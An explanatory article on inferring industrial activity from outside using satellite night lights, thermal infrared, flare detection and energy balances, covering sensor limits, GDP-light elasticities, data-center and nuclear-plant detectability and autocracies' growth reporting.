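# Remote sensing of industrial activity through night lights, thermal infrared and emissions

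## What an industry gives off and what can be recorded from outside

Remote sensing of industrial activity means working out what factories, smelters and similar sites are doing without going inside them. Most of the measurements come from satellites, which record light at night, heat and exhaust gases. Others come from the grid's electricity records. Economists use these measurements to estimate output where official statistics come late or look doubtful, and atmospheric scientists use them to trace pollution to its sources. Arms-control researchers use them to tell whether a reactor or an enrichment plant is running. Enrichment plants raise the share of fissile uranium-235 in uranium for use in reactors or weapons. All of this is possible because any site that uses energy must also release it.

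### The energy balance

Nearly all the energy that people use ends as heat in the air or the ground. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a short note from an American consortium for atmospheric research, derives this from the second law of thermodynamics: energy tends towards less ordered forms, and heat is where that tendency ends. A motor's work turns into friction, a computer chip warms as current passes through it, and the light of an indoor lamp warms the walls that absorb it. For a site that has run steadily for some days, so that its walls and machines have stopped warming up, the account is

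electricity + fuel + absorbed sunlight = waste heat + escaping light + energy stored in products.

The last term is practically zero for a data center and small for most factories, except those that make lime, cement or metal. In *Heat Loss Quantification and Heat Transfer in Rotary Kilns for Calcination*, Qasim, Gunnarsson and colleagues (2025) modelled a kiln that burns 62.4 megawatts (MW) of propane to turn limestone into lime, and found that 45% of the input passed into the material. Some of that energy is released as heat when the lime cools, but the rest stays in the lime as chemical energy. Measuring only the heat leaving such a kiln would therefore underestimate the power going in.

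An imaginary plant with a flat roof of 200 by 250 metres draws 80 MW of electricity from the grid and burns 20 MW of natural gas. Its total of 100 MW is large but not rare. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) lists more than 350 data center campuses above 100 MW that developers have announced since early 2021. The split that follows is illustrative, but each part is realistic.

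Most of the heat, say 91 MW, leaves through the cooling system. *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) gives a similar share for gaseous diffusion, an old and energy-intensive way of enriching uranium, in which more than 90% of the electricity becomes heat that cooling towers or a nearby body of water must carry off. If our plant uses river water and warms it by 15 °C, it needs about 1.5 cubic metres a second and leaves a warm patch downstream. If it uses wet cooling towers, they evaporate up to 37 litres of water a second, and most of the 91 MW leaves in the water vapour. A thermal camera overhead records little of that heat, because water molecules in the air radiate mostly at wavelengths that the air above absorbs. The camera detects the plume only where the vapour has condensed into droplets, which is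 also where the eye can see it.

Hot flue gas from the gas flame leaves through a stack, carrying perhaps 5 MW of heat, about 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide an hour and a much smaller amount of NOx, the two nitrogen oxides that form when fuel burns in air. The gases are more useful to an outside observer than the heat they carry, because they drift downwind for kilometres and each absorbs sunlight at its own wavelengths.

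Just under 4 MW of heat escapes through the roof, or 78 watts per square metre. In a light wind, a roof loses very roughly 20 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the air, so this one is about 4 °C warmer than the roof of an idle building next door. That difference is a usable signal at night, but at noon the sun delivers around 50 MW to the same roof. If the roof absorbs half of that, sunlight heats it six times as strongly as the machines below do.

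Outdoor lamps use the last 0.1 MW, a thousandth of the plant's power. They are among the easiest things to record, since the surrounding land is dark. But they are poor evidence of whether the machines are running, because guards need light either way.

Grid meters record the electricity a factory uses, and the power station that supplies it gives off waste heat. Zhang and von Hippel put the efficiency of the Chernobyl reactors at about 33%, so every megawatt of electricity a factory took from them required about three megawatts of heat, of which about two escaped at the station. Modern gas-fired stations are more efficient, but a site that burns fuel to generate its own power still gives off far more heat than one that buys the same power from the grid. Uptime Institute reports that the developers of the largest proposed AI campuses, at several gigawatts each, intend to build and run off-grid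 supplies of this kind.

### A ladder of sizes

Industrial facilities vary widely in power. Qasim and colleagues tested a small research kiln, 2.9 metres long and rated at 150 kW. They also report that a working 116 MW cement kiln loses 27% of its heat in flue gas and about 11% through its steel shell. The Tomago aluminium smelter, the largest electricity user in Australia, has a nearly constant load of about 950 MW, according to RenewEconomy's *Australia's biggest aluminium smelter gets $2.5 billion to help transition from coal* (2026). According to an official statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, that is more than a tenth of the New South Wales grid.

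Data centers have now reached the same size. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with room for about 1,037 MW of computing equipment. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The New Carlisle figure is a capacity, not a measured load, and cooling and other overheads would add roughly a fifth to it. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at more than 600 exajoules, an average of 19 million MW.

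| Site | Power (MW) | Kind of power | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop with a few dozen machine tools | about 0.1 | electricity | rough estimate |
| Research kiln | 0.15 | fuel or electricity | Qasim and colleagues |
| Cement kiln | 116 | fuel | Qasim and colleagues |
| Tomago aluminium smelter | 950 | electricity | RenewEconomy |
| New Carlisle data center | 1,037 | electricity, computing equipment only | Epoch AI |
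| Portsmouth gaseous-diffusion plant, Ohio, at full output | 2,260 | electricity | Zhang and von Hippel |
| Steelworks making 5 million tonnes a year from ore | about 3,200 | fuel, mostly coal | rough estimate, at 20 gigajoules per tonne |
| World energy supply | 19,000,000 | all kinds | Energy Institute |

Our 100 MW plant thus accounts for about one part in 190,000 of world energy use. No global total is accurate enough to reveal it, so an observer has to look at the plant's site.

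### What a sensor records

A satellite image is a grid of pixels, each holding one reading for one patch of ground. The reading is usually of radiance, the light or infrared power that leaves a surface in a given direction, per unit of area and solid angle. The sensor adds up the radiation from the whole patch without recording where in the patch it came from, so a small source is averaged with its surroundings. ASTER, a thermal camera that has flown on a NASA satellite since 1999, has pixels 90 metres wide. Our plant's roof covers about six of them. A workshop 30 metres square would fill a ninth of one, and if its roof were 4 °C too warm, the pixel's reading would rise by less than half a degree.

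Smaller pixels would help, but in the thermal infrared they require a much larger telescope mirror. Surfaces at everyday temperatures radiate mainly at long wavelengths, and satellites observe them between 8 and 14 micrometres, where the air is fairly transparent. As Zhang and von Hippel point out, these wavelengths are about 20 times longer than those of visible light, and the blurring of an image grows in proportion to wavelength. From 705 kilometres up, resolving one metre takes a mirror about 0.4 metres across in visible light and more than 8 metres across at 10 micrometres.

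A sensor with fine pixels also usually records a narrow strip of ground on each pass, so it takes longer to cover the same place again. This interval is called the revisit time, and NASA gives the example of Landsat 8, which returns every 16 days. Operators have shortened it by flying more satellites. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* describes two ways of doing so in 2026. Planet photographs much of the Earth daily with about 200 satellites. Vantor has 10 that can resolve an object the size of a cutting board and return to chosen spots 15 times a day, but they cannot cover the globe as Planet's do, so somebody has to choose where they look.

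Cloud lengthens the interval between usable images because it blocks visible light and most thermal infrared. According to NASA's *Cloudy Earth*, cloud typically covers about 67% of the Earth's surface, and only 30% of skies over land are completely clear. A satellite that passes every 16 days makes about 23 passes a year, of which perhaps seven would be clear at an average place on land, and fewer in the wet tropics. These percentages depend on the instrument. King et al. (2013), in *Spatial and Temporal Distribution of Clouds Observed by MODIS*, call cloud fraction an ill-defined property because it varies with the sensor's pixel size and the faintest cloud it can detect.

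### Noise, background and the detection limit

Two images of the same unchanging roof would differ slightly because the detector and its electronics fluctuate at random. In a thermal sensor, this sensor noise sets the temperature sensitivity, which is the smallest temperature difference the sensor can distinguish from the noise. ASTER's is 0.2 °C. According to eoPortal's *Thermal Imaging*, HotSat-1, a commercial satellite that SatVu launched in 2023, had pixels as small as 3.5 metres but could distinguish only differences of 2 °C or more. It recorded much finer detail than ASTER but was ten times less sensitive, a common tradeoff because a smaller patch of ground sends less radiation to the detector.

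A surface near 27 °C gives off about 6 watts per square metre more for each degree of warming, so a temperature sensitivity of 0.2 °C corresponds to about 1 watt per square metre. The process buildings at Portsmouth consumed about 2,600 watts per square metre. In theory, less than a thousandth of the plant's power would have been enough to show, but only if an analyst could find warming as small as the sensitivity.

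In practice, background variation, the ordinary differences between places and times, can hide a source or imitate one. Dark roofs warm up more in the sun than pale ones, concrete cools more slowly after dusk than sheet metal, and wind carries heat away from every warm surface. In a Landsat image of Portsmouth from one March morning, the process buildings stand out. In another, from a February morning three years earlier, they are much fainter, although steam from the cooling towers shows that the plant was running. Zhang and von Hippel suspect that a brisk winter wind caused the difference.

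The detection limit takes all this into account. It is the weakest source that a given method finds reliably under stated conditions, and both "reliably" and "stated conditions" need numbers before the term means anything. Suppose that sensor noise and background variation are independent, with standard deviations σₙ and σ_b. Together they scatter the readings by

σ = √(σₙ² + σ_b²).

An analyst who wants few false alarms might flag only readings more than 3σ above normal. A source that raises the average reading to 3σ will then go unnoticed half the time. The detection limit is about 4.6σ, the level a source has to reach to be found 19 times out of 20.

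We can apply the formula to our plant's roof, which has an excess of 4 °C, using a sensor as good as ASTER. If roof temperatures in the district have a standard deviation of 2 °C, the detection limit is about 9 °C, and the plant can't be distinguished from its neighbours. A perfect sensor would lower that limit by less than a tenth of a degree. If the analyst instead compares the roof with earlier images of the same roof, taken at the same hour and in similar weather, and these scatter by only 0.7 °C, the limit falls to 3.4 °C. The plant can then be detected with the same satellite because the analyst already knows more about the roof's usual temperature.

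### Measuring, checking and finding

Analysts have the most prior knowledge when they are measuring an economy already known to exist. They don't have to detect any particular factory, so they can add up the light or gas over a whole region and measure how the total changes with economic output. Independent errors largely cancel in that total. If 10,000 similar sites each have an error of 50%, the total is off by about 0.5%. Errors that all the sites share, such as those from a national change in the type of street lamp, do not cancel.

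Checking whether a known site is running is harder, because errors can't average out across many sites. But the analyst knows where to point the satellite, what the site normally looks like and how long its process takes. Plutonium production needs at least several weeks of irradiation, so Zhang and von Hippel judged that a satellite returning every few days was quick enough. In *China's Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing Facility Begins Operation*, Kobayashi (2026) infers from periodic steam since January 2026 that a plant in Gansu province has probably started operating.

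Some processes are much harder to detect from outside. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) contrasts North Korea's reactors, which are easy to monitor in commercial images, with its enrichment plants, which have few distinctive features and few outward signs of operation. A plant that does not stand out in an image may still be running. When Landsat-5 recorded the Chinese enrichment plant at Lanzhou in February 1989, the process building did not stand out. Zhang and von Hippel could not tell whether the plant was off or whether the building, which was 60 metres wide, was too weak a source to show up in 120-metre pixels.

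An analyst searching for a site that is on no list knows neither its location nor its history. Every warm roof in the country is a candidate, and because even a rare coincidence will occur many times among millions of roofs, the threshold for flagging one has to be higher. Sharp images of the right place may also not exist. Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications* notes that high-resolution coverage concentrates on high-priority areas, while secret programmes are likely to be elsewhere, and that ordering new images of remote places can cost too much.

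Epoch AI's *Methodology* suggests that data centers are easier to measure than to find. Once the group has located a site, it can count the cooling fans in an image and usually estimate the power capacity to within a factor of 1.4. But it learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases, and in December 2026 it estimated that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79%. Part of the shortfall is deliberate, since the list mostly leaves out older sites. Even though data centers are large buildings that most owners have no wish to hide, Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 MW are easy to miss.

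A secret plant can be far smaller than that. According to Zhang and von Hippel, enriching enough uranium for one weapon a year by gaseous diffusion takes an average of about 1.5 MW of electricity. Centrifuges, which have replaced diffusion, need roughly a tenth as much, about the same as the research kiln.

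## Night lights as a measure of output

Lighting uses a tiny share of an industry's power, but it has become one of the most popular satellite measures in economics. Economists use it because the record covers nearly every inhabited place on Earth since 1992, including countries that publish poor economic statistics or none. To estimate output, an analyst has to convert the light into a brightness reading and then convert brightness into gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces in a year, and both conversions introduce errors.

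### From lamp to number

The long record of night lights comes from the US Air Force's Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), which since the 1970s has flown a sensor that amplifies faint light so that forecasters can see clouds by moonlight. The sensor also picks up lamps. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) introduced economists to these data. It uses yearly averages on a grid of cells just under a square kilometre in area, with the brightness of each cell recorded as a whole number from 0 (no light) to 63 (the brightest).

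The brightness value recorded for each cell is a rough measure of its light. Anything above the ceiling of 63 is also recorded as 63, which is known as saturation, so the middle of a rich city can double its light without changing the data. Only 0.1% of cells reach the ceiling worldwide, but 1.6% do in the Netherlands. The sensor's amplification also varied, nobody recorded the setting, and the low-light sensor was never calibrated against a known source. A reading of 30 may therefore stand for different amounts of light in 1995 and 2005.

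DMSP images are also blurred. As Elvidge, Baugh and colleagues (2013) explain in *Why VIIRS data are superior to DMSP for mapping nighttime lights*, the satellite averages its readings on board into pixels 5 kilometres wide. Each cell in the published grid therefore contains light from several kilometres around.

VIIRS, a newer weather-satellite instrument, fixed most of these problems. It records night lights and infrared sources over the whole globe every night. Its night-light pixels are 742 metres wide, and city lights do not saturate it. Its operators calibrate it in orbit with sunlight, so its readings are true radiances, in nanowatts (billionths of a watt) per square centimetre per steradian, the unit of solid angle. According to NASA's *Black Marble* page, three satellites carry the instrument, launched in 2011, 2017 and 2022.

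Chinese satellites have since taken much sharper images. In *Limits to Measuring Rural Economic Activity and Household Well-being from Space*, Gibson, Zhang and colleagues compare two of these satellites, Luojia-01 and SDGSAT-1, with the older instruments.

| Instrument | Night-light data since | Pixel width | Local time of the night reading | Brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMSP | 1992 (digital archive) | 5 km | evening until 2013, then about 3:00 | 64 |
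| VIIRS | 2012 | 742 m | about 1:30 | 16,384 |
| Luojia-01 | 2018 | 130 m | about 21:30 | 16,384 |
| SDGSAT-1 | 2021 | 10 m, or 40 m in colour | about 21:00 | 65,536 |

A small field test in Xiyang, a village in Henan province, shows the difference in sharpness. One of the researchers travelled outwards from the main crossroads and took a photograph every kilometre. Three kilometres out, there were only crops and an unlit path. Readings there from the two Chinese satellites were 7% of their value at the crossroads, while those from DMSP and VIIRS were still 67%. The sharper images are less frequent, however, because SDGSAT-1 returns to a place only every 11 days.

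Moonlight reaches the ground at the hour of the satellite's pass on about half the nights of a lunar month. The older practice was to throw those nights away. NASA's *Black Marble User Guide* (2025) describes how the agency now subtracts the moonlight instead. In simplified form,

recorded radiance = (lamplight + moonlight reflected by the ground) × share passing through the air + moonlight scattered by the air.

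Suppose the sensor records 5 units of light, 1 of which comes from scattering in the air. If the air lets through 80% of the light from the ground, the ground sent up 4 / 0.8 = 5 units. If 2 of those are reflected moonlight, the lamps account for 3. NASA calculates the moon's brightness for each night and takes the ground's reflectivity from daytime images by the same instrument. NASA's *VIIRS Black Marble ATBD*, the technical description of the method, reports a test on unlit ground in 30 regions worldwide. With more than half of the moon's disc lit, the regional averages ranged from 1.8 to 4.6 nanowatts before correction and were all below 0.5 afterward.

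Analysts have to discard cloudy readings. *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Beyer, Hu and Yao, 2022) reports that a VIIRS pixel in the median developing country has just five usable readings a month. Near the poles, sunlight on summer nights makes whole months of readings unusable.

Fires also add unwanted light to the data. With DMSP, analysts separated wildfires from lamps by how long they lasted, which left gas flares and industrial flames in the data. VIIRS also has an infrared band that detects flames but not lamps. Flares matter little for national totals. When Henderson and colleagues removed every area where flares dominate, which held 3.1% of the light on land, their main result barely changed. They had to drop Equatorial Guinea because nearly all its light comes from flares.

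Economists usually download a composite, which is the average of all the usable readings in a month or a year. The Earth Observation Group, an American team founded in 1994, has made 65 annual and over 650 monthly products, according to *Fifty years of nightly global low-light imaging satellite observations*. Averaging reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of the number of readings, so a DMSP annual composite, which uses 39 nights on average, has about a sixth of the noise of a single night. Averaging does not remove the effects of changes in the instrument. For example, recorded light rose worldwide when the operators recalibrated VIIRS in January 2017.

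### Growth in light and growth in GDP

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a one percent change in another. Henderson and colleagues wanted the elasticity of GDP with respect to light, and estimated it with the regression

ln(GDP) = ψ × ln(light per unit of area) + country effect + year effect + error,

which has one observation for each country in each year. Because of the logarithms, ψ is the elasticity. The country effect absorbs whatever stays the same within a country, such as a national habit of lighting motorways. The year effect absorbs whatever changes everywhere at once, such as the switch to a more sensitive satellite. What remains is the link between unusual growth in a country's light and unusual growth in its GDP.

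Across 188 countries from 1992 to 2008, the estimate of ψ, the elasticity of GDP with respect to light, was 0.277, with a standard error of 0.031. If a country's light grew by an extra 10%, its GDP was typically about 2.7% higher. After accounting for country and year effects, light explained only about a fifth of the remaining variation in GDP. A comparison of only the beginning and end of the period, for 170 countries, gave an estimate of 0.320.

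It would be a mistake to turn the 0.277 upside down and conclude that 1% more GDP brings 3.6% more light. Much of the variation in recorded light has nothing to do with output, and noise of this kind pulls a regression coefficient towards zero. Suppose that light really grows by β percent for each percent of economic growth, and that s is the share of the variance in light growth that real economic growth produces. Then

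ψ = s / β.

Henderson and colleagues put β, the elasticity of night lights with respect to GDP, at just over one. Since ψ, the coefficient from regressing GDP growth on light growth, is near 0.3, the share of variance in light growth that comes from GDP growth (s) must be about a third. The remaining two-thirds or so comes partly from sensor error and partly from differences in what countries produce. More steel and more software both add to GDP, they point out, but steel adds more visible light.

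Individual countries can differ widely from the average relation between light and GDP. Indonesia's GDP fell by 13% in the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, but its recorded light fell by only 6%. Lamps are durable, and people do not take down street lights in a recession. The paper recommends the data mainly for measuring growth over many years.

A loose measure is still worth having where the official one is loose too, since an average of two noisy estimates is better than either if their errors are unrelated. The best weight to put on the official figure is

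λ = (φ − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²),

where φ is the share of the variance in official growth rates that is real and ρ is the correlation between official growth and growth in light. For poorer countries ρ² was about 0.3. If 90% of the variance in official figures is real, they should get a weight of 0.86 and lights only 0.14. If 65% is real, each should get half, and that is roughly where Henderson and colleagues ended up for the countries with the worst statistics.

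Chen and Nordhaus (2011), in *Using luminosity data as a proxy for economic statistics*, used a similar method but gave lights a lower weight. They sorted countries into grades by the quality of their statistics. In countries with high grades, the errors in official figures were small compared with those in the lights data, so lights added little. The US National Science Foundation quotes Nordhaus as saying that official accounts for the lowest grades, D and E, are so poor that "lights may have value added here".

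### Carrying an elasticity to another setting

In November 2016 India's government cancelled the country's two largest banknotes overnight. India has no official GDP figures for its districts, so Chodorow-Reich and colleagues (2020) used VIIRS to estimate the damage. They found that the shock had reduced light by 12 percentage points, and multiplied this by the elasticity from Henderson and colleagues:

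0.3 × 12 = 3.6 percentage points of lost output.

Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, object to multiplying the 12 by the 0.3 elasticity because the same elasticity may not hold in both settings. The 0.3 came from whole countries, yearly averages and DMSP images up to 2008, whereas the 12 came from districts, quarterly data and VIIRS images of a later period. Borrowing elasticities in this way is common, and they list 20 studies that do it, many in leading journals. On a scale of six geographical levels from the nation down to the pixel, the borrowed elasticities came on average from three levels above the places they were applied to.

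They estimated the elasticity for counties in China and the United States and districts in Indonesia, and found that it changes with the size of the unit. In China and Indonesia it is higher for provinces than for the small areas inside them, and higher in cities than outside them. In the United States, where recorded light has been falling while GDP grows, both patterns are reversed. In simulations, merging small units into large ones more than doubled the elasticity when the gap between city and countryside was as large as China's, and cut it by more than half when the gap matched the American one, so no single correction factor could fix both.

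Across 3,109 American counties from 2012 to 2019, the elasticity between night light and output was 0.18. When Gibson, Kim and Li split each county's light into the lit area and its average brightness, the elasticity was 0.27 for area and 0.03 for brightness. Nearly all the information about output therefore came from whether dark ground had become lit. They give the example of a diner in Iowa that adds some lit outdoor tables and stays open until nine because higher grain prices have given local farmers more to spend. VIIRS misses this growth because the new lamps are too weak to detect and the diner closes long before the satellite passes over at 1:30 a.m. It does detect a new suburb in Arizona, where the street lamps stay on all night.

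With the American county figure, India's 12 points of lost light would mean 2.2 points of lost output. But the true factor may be higher than 0.3, because the noise that shrinks ψ in the formula above belongs to individual readings, and averaging over many districts removes much of it. Beyer and colleagues tried to remove the shrinkage in a study of quarterly growth in 117 countries from 2013 to 2020, using the number of cloud-free VIIRS readings in each country to judge how noisy its light data were. They found that in emerging and developing economies, 1% more GDP went with 1.55% more light. This elasticity measures the change in light for a given change in GDP, the reverse of the 0.277, so the 12 points must be divided by it, which gives 7.7 points of lost output. Depending on the published elasticity used, the same fall in light could therefore imply a mild slowdown or a deep recession.

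Quarterly data are also very noisy. The middle half of GDP growth rates ranged from 1.0 to 4.5%, while the middle half of growth rates in light ranged from −6 to 16%. Beyer and colleagues removed the top and bottom 5% of the light figures, and report that the correlation with GDP was poor without this trimming. They nevertheless calculate that the best estimate of growth puts a weight of 67% on lights and 33% on official figures, which is far more weight on lights than Chen and Nordhaus gave. One would expect lights to get less weight at shorter intervals, since noise has less time to average out.

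### Better data and smaller places

Some of the weakness comes from flaws in the old images. In *Illuminating the Global South*, Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) corrected for these and built a continuous series from 1992 to 2023. They ranked saturated cells by their brightness in a few special DMSP images that did not saturate, then assigned them values in that order from a statistical distribution of city brightness. To correct for blurring, they measured how far the readings of dim cells on the edge of darkness depended on bright neighbours, and subtracted the predicted spill from every lit cell. This raised the share of the world measured as unlit in 2012 from 88 to 91%.

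Joining the repaired DMSP series to VIIRS was harder. To make the two comparable, a machine-learning model trained on data from 2013, when both instruments were recording, converted VIIRS images into what DMSP would have recorded. The later data therefore lose some detail.

Chiovelli and colleagues checked the repaired series against household surveys from 34 African countries, censuses in Mozambique, and village data from Indonesia and India. It tracked wealth, schooling and electrification more closely than the raw series did, especially for small areas and for changes over time. The repairs made little difference for large provinces, presumably because the blurring already averages out there.

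Chen, Ursavaş and Mendez (2024), in *Can higher-quality nighttime lights predict sectoral GDP across subnational regions?*, compared night light with the output of each sector in 81 Turkish provinces from 2004 to 2020. When they compared the provinces' averages over the whole period, 1% more light went with 1.14% more industrial output, 1.00% more services output and 0.57% more agricultural output. Light alone accounted for 77% of the variation in industrial output between provinces.

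For changes within a province from year to year, the elasticity for industry was 0.002, with a standard error of 0.028. Provinces with many factories are brighter than those with few, but they do not get measurably brighter in years when their factories do well. This may be partly because a neural network reconstructed the images before 2013 from DMSP data. However, the relation was also weak for the American counties, which had real VIIRS data.

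Gibson, Zhang and colleagues tested whether night lights had performed badly as a measure in rural areas because the sensors were poor or because farming gives off too little light. They compared the instruments across 1,460 rural counties in China, and in 265 townships for which they had census data on every household's income. DMSP does miss a lot of light. In North Korea, 77% of the counties that looked entirely dark in its images were lit in those from VIIRS. But the newest satellites, which produce more detailed images and pass over at a better time in the evening, did not consistently predict farm output, public revenue or poverty any better than the older ones. This suggests that the low light from farming explains much of the poor performance.

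### Overstated growth in autocracies

Governments can't easily tamper with a foreign satellite, which makes night lights attractive for checking official claims. The best-known attempt is Luis Martínez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022). Martínez ran a regression much like the one above on DMSP data, but let the elasticity vary with how authoritarian a government was. The same growth in light was associated with more reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies. If the excess is exaggeration, autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%, so true growth of 3% is reported as roughly 4%.

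The elasticity may also differ for reasons other than false reporting. Gibson, Kim and Li found large differences between China and the United States at the county level, and false reporting alone can't plausibly explain the gap between Chinese cities and their surroundings. Martínez tested for many other explanations, including economic structure, urbanisation and electrification, and still found a difference in elasticity, but these tests may have missed a relevant factor.

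The formula for ψ implies that it could also be higher in autocracies because their real growth varies more, even if their statistics are accurate. If β is 1 and the noise in light growth has twice the variance of real economic growth, ψ is 0.33. If real growth in autocracies has 50% more variance and the noise is unchanged, ψ rises to 0.43. That is nearly 30% higher, close to the size of the whole effect.

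Other parts of the evidence are harder to explain in this way. The gap appeared in the components of GDP that depend on government information, but not in those that outsiders can check. It also widened when leaders had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth. Beyer and colleagues, using a different satellite and later years, found less overstatement in countries where citizens have more voice and the press is freer. However, they also used light as their benchmark, so their result does not remove the doubt about whether light relates to output in the same way everywhere. The evidence that autocracies exaggerate on average is fairly strong, but the 35% figure is much less secure and cannot be used to correct any particular country's data.

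### A single site

Elasticities describe whole economies and are of little use for monitoring a single plant, where the relevant quantity is the number of lamps needed for detection. A convenient detection floor for VIIRS is a radiance of 0.5 nanowatts per square centimetre per steradian, which equals 5 millionths of a watt per square metre per steradian. A pixel 742 metres wide covers 550,000 square metres, so at this radiance it sends 2.75 watts upwards into each steradian. If the lit ground looks equally bright from every angle, the total upward light is π times as much, or about 9 watts.

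Sources disagree about the sensor's detection limit. The designers had to meet a minimum of 3 nanowatts, but *Suomi NPP Day/Night Band (DNB) low light radiometry* (Liao and Liang, 2015) reports useful images at lower radiances. Elvidge and colleagues give 0.2 in one place and 0.02 in another, and one of these is presumably an error. In NASA's 30 test regions, unlit ground had an average reading of 0.08 to 0.70 after all corrections.

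| Radiance (nanowatts per cm² per steradian) | Basis | Upward light from one pixel (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or 0.2 | Elvidge and colleagues | 0.3 or 3.5 |
| 0.08 to 0.70 | NASA, unlit ground after correction | 1.3 to 12 |
| 0.5 | NASA's target for its product | 9 |
| 3.0 | Liao and Liang, design minimum | 52 |

A value of 0.5 is reasonable for most places, though slightly optimistic for some. The full detection limit also depends on how much the background varies from night to night. It should be below 0.5 for long averages over dark, stable land, and will be above 0.5 for a single night near a town.

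If an LED lamp turns 40% of its electricity into light and the ground reflects 10% of that upwards, 9 watts of upward light takes a little over 200 watts of electricity, about the power of two ordinary street lamps. The same calculation for DMSP, which has a 25-square-kilometre pixel and a similar detection limit, gives about 390 watts of upward light. An experiment described by the World Bank supports this estimate. Researchers took lamps to dark parts of Colorado and New Mexico, and needed a bank of 1,000-watt sodium lamps, with aluminium shields to direct the light, before DMSP detected them. Even then, according to Gibson, Kim and Li, DMSP detected the lamps on only half the nights.

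The imaginary 100 MW plant of the previous section has 0.1 MW of outdoor lamps. On the same assumptions, they send up about 4,000 watts, more than 400 times the floor if they all lie within one pixel. The reading does not change if the machines stop and the lamps stay on. If the lamps go off while the machines keep running, the plant disappears from the image, except for any open flames or glowing metal. VIIRS records night lights at wavelengths of 0.5 to 0.9 micrometres, where a roof at everyday temperatures emits less than a hundred-billionth of the light needed to detect it. A village with twenty 100-watt street lamps reads nine times the floor, although its lighting uses only 2 kilowatts, a fifty-thousandth of the plant's power.

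Outdoor lighting peaks before 22:00, and VIIRS passes at 1:30, so it misses the lamps of a plant that shuts at midnight. SDGSAT-1, which passes earlier, could record them. A change in brightness may also reflect only a change of lamps. VIIRS does not detect blue light below 0.5 micrometres, where a white LED emits perhaps a fifth of its output, but it does detect the invisible near-infrared light from older sodium lamps. A town that replaces sodium lamps with LEDs can therefore look dimmer to VIIRS even if it looks just as bright to residents. SDGSAT-1 records red, green and blue separately, which helps an analyst recognise such a change.

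Night images are most useful when light appears on land that used to be dark. Henderson and colleagues give the example of Ilakaka, a truck stop in southern Madagascar with no recorded light from 1992 to 1998. Sapphires and rubies were discovered nearby in late 1998, and over the next five years a bright patch grew there as the population rose towards 20,000. The satellites recorded light from the town rather than from the mining. A new plant with a large workforce would probably show up in the same way, through its housing and roads, but an automated plant without outdoor lamps would leave the image dark.

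## Infrared light from furnaces, kilns and flares

Besides lamps, VIIRS detects flames and molten metal in several infrared bands. A blast furnace must be hot to make iron, so these readings are closer to evidence of production than lamplight is, at least for industries that expose something very hot to the sky.

### Why a small flame stands out

Planck's law gives the radiance B of a hot surface at each wavelength λ:

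B = (2hc² / λ⁵) × 1 / (exp(hc / λkT) − 1)

Here h is Planck's constant, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant. T is the temperature in kelvins (K), which are Celsius degrees counted from absolute zero, so 0 °C is 273 K. The formula holds for an ideal black surface, and real surfaces radiate somewhat less.

Because temperature appears inside the exponential in Planck's law, heating a surface raises its radiance much more at short wavelengths than at long ones. At 10 micrometres, a square metre of burning gas at 1,800 K is about 116 times as bright as a square metre of ground at 17 °C, and at 1.6 micrometres it is about 170 billion times as bright.

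That ratio matters because VIIRS averages the flame over a pixel of at least 550,000 square metres. At 10 micrometres, a one-square-metre flame would make the pixel look a hundredth of a degree warmer, which is far too little for any thermal satellite to detect. At 1.6 micrometres, the ground emits almost nothing at night, and the same flame is about four times as bright as the weakest source the sensor can detect.

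Reflected sunlight hides such small sources from VIIRS by day. Its short-wavelength infrared bands were designed for daytime pictures, and similar instruments switch theirs off after dark. VIIRS keeps recording in these bands at night, when they detect little except sensor noise and very hot objects.

### From brightness to temperature and power

The Earth Observation Group, the American team that also makes night-light composites, turned this into a method called Nightfire. *VIIRS Nightfire* (Elvidge, Zhizhin and colleagues, 2013) described the first version, which searched for hot pixels at 1.6 micrometres and then looked at the same pixels in other bands. The group has since added a band at 2.25 micrometres and separate searches for hot pixels in the other bands.

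Nightfire processes one minute of data at a time, about two million pixels. In each of the four shorter bands, it flags any pixel at least four standard deviations brighter than the mean. If the noise followed a normal distribution, about 60 pixels a minute would be flagged by chance in each band. Nightfire therefore calculates a temperature only if a second band also detects the source, and two bands would flag the same pixel by chance only about once in 500 minutes.

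The two longest bands, at 3.7 and 4.05 micrometres, need a different test because the ground and clouds also radiate at those wavelengths. Nightfire plots each pixel's reading in one band against its reading in the other. Pixels of ordinary land, sea and cloud fall along a narrow diagonal, and a pixel well off it contains something hot.

The algorithm fits a single Planck curve to a source that appears only in the shorter-wavelength bands. If the source also appears in the longer ones, it fits one curve for the source and another for the cooler background. It adjusts temperature and size until the curves match the readings as closely as possible.

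The table shows how much a flare with an area of one square metre, burning at 1,800 K directly below the satellite in perfectly clear air, would add to the pixel's radiance. The values are calculated from Planck's law, in watts per square metre per steradian per micrometre. The limits in the last column come from *Extending Nighttime Combustion Source Detection Limits with Short Wavelength VIIRS Data* (Elvidge, Zhizhin and colleagues, 2019).

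| Wavelength (micrometres) | Flare of 1 square metre | Ground at 17 °C | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.043 | practically 0 | 0.034 |
| 1.24 | 0.117 | practically 0 | 0.088 |
| 1.61 | 0.141 | 0.0000005 | 0.036 |
| 2.25 | 0.111 | 0.0005 | 0.023 |
| 3.7 | 0.041 | 0.26 | 0.041 |
| 4.05 | 0.032 | 0.52 | 0.012 |

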